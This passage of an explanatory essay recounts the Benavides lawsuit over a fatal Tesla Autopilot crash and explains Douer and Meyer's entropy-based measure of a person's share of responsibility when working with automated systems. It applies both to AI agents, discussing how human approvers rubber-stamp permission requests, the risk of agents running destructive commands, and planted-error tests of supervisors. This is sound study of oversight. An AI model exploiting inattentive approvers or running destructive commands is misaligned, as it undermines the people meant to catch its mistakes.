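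In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. McGee had admitted driving carelessly, but Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the claim about inadequate warnings survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks described in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

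In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensation is Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million.

The split fits Awad and colleagues' finding, since both sides had erred and the human got twice as much blame. But the punitive damages were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which does not fit the finding or the lenience that the researchers feared.

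Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla appealed. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They call such verdicts an "innovation tax". The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

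The plaintiffs had said that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The business groups reply that these were not standard in 2019 and that the braking could have caused new accidents by reacting to phantom hazards. That objection is reasonable for the braking but weaker for the limit on location, which would have kept Autopilot off roads with intersections without requiring the car to identify hazards.

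McGee met nearly all of the principle's conditions. He had the brake and full authority, and he would have had the information if he had looked up. That makes him responsible, but not solely responsible. Tesla had years to decide where Autopilot would work and how the car would respond to an inattentive driver. The equivalent safeguards for an agent are a limit on which systems it can reach, a check on whether the approver is reading, and an automatic block on destructive commands. A developer that leaves these out and encourages customers to stop watching could face a similar argument. *Benavides* would be only a loose precedent, because it applied Florida law to a death and an injury, and the appeal could still reverse it.

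### Calculating a person's share

A jury's 33 per cent is a judgement, and another jury might have chosen 20 or 60. The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes when working with an automated system. They ask how uncertain the outcome still is once the system's output is known:

human share = uncertainty left once the output is known ÷ uncertainty beforehand

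The person's share is zero if the outcome always follows the output, and 100 per cent if the outcome can't be predicted from the output at all.

Uncertainty here is entropy, which information theorists measure in bits. A system that recommends "grant" or "refuse" for loans, each half the time, produces one bit of uncertainty. A loan officer who departs from 5 per cent of its recommendations, equally often in each direction, leaves

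−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The officer's share is therefore about 29 per cent. The table gives the result for other rates.

| How often the person departs from the output | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 per cent |
| 1 per cent of the time | 8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 29 per cent |

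The odd-looking result in the last row follows from the definition, because an officer who nearly always does the opposite of what the system recommends is as predictable as one who nearly always obeys.

The measure can help identify people who have responsibility in name only. A company may call its loan officers the final decision-makers, but if they depart from the system's recommendation only once in a hundred cases, they have little influence on who gets a loan. Douer and Meyer tested the measure in laboratory experiments, published in 2021, in which people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The calculated shares of responsibility matched how responsible people felt fairly well. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had an excellent system. They overrode it too often, so they took on more responsibility than was good for the results.

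The measure has serious gaps as a guide to blame. It does not distinguish reversals that correct errors from those that introduce them. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a careful officer might reverse exactly those 50 and leave no errors. A careless officer who reversed 50 at random would, on average, correct two or three and make the rest wrong, leaving about 95 errors. The measure gives both officers a share of 29 per cent.

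The measure also rewards neglect, because a supervisor who stops reading and approves everything has a zero share of responsibility, although the failure to read may be the main fault. It averages over many cases, so it cannot show who was responsible for a particular accident. It omits choices people made beforehand, such as leaving a production key on a computer.

The result even depends on what counts as an output. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Every request amounts to "run this", so knowing the output does not reduce uncertainty about whether the command will run. The formula therefore gives users a share of 100 per cent, which implies complete control. It would give them the same share if they chose at random which 3 per cent to refuse.

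Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, gives a more useful number. A deployer could run the same test on its own supervisors, with their usual workload and time per decision. If they miss most of the planted errors, the deployer learns before any accident that it has given them a responsibility they cannot carry out.
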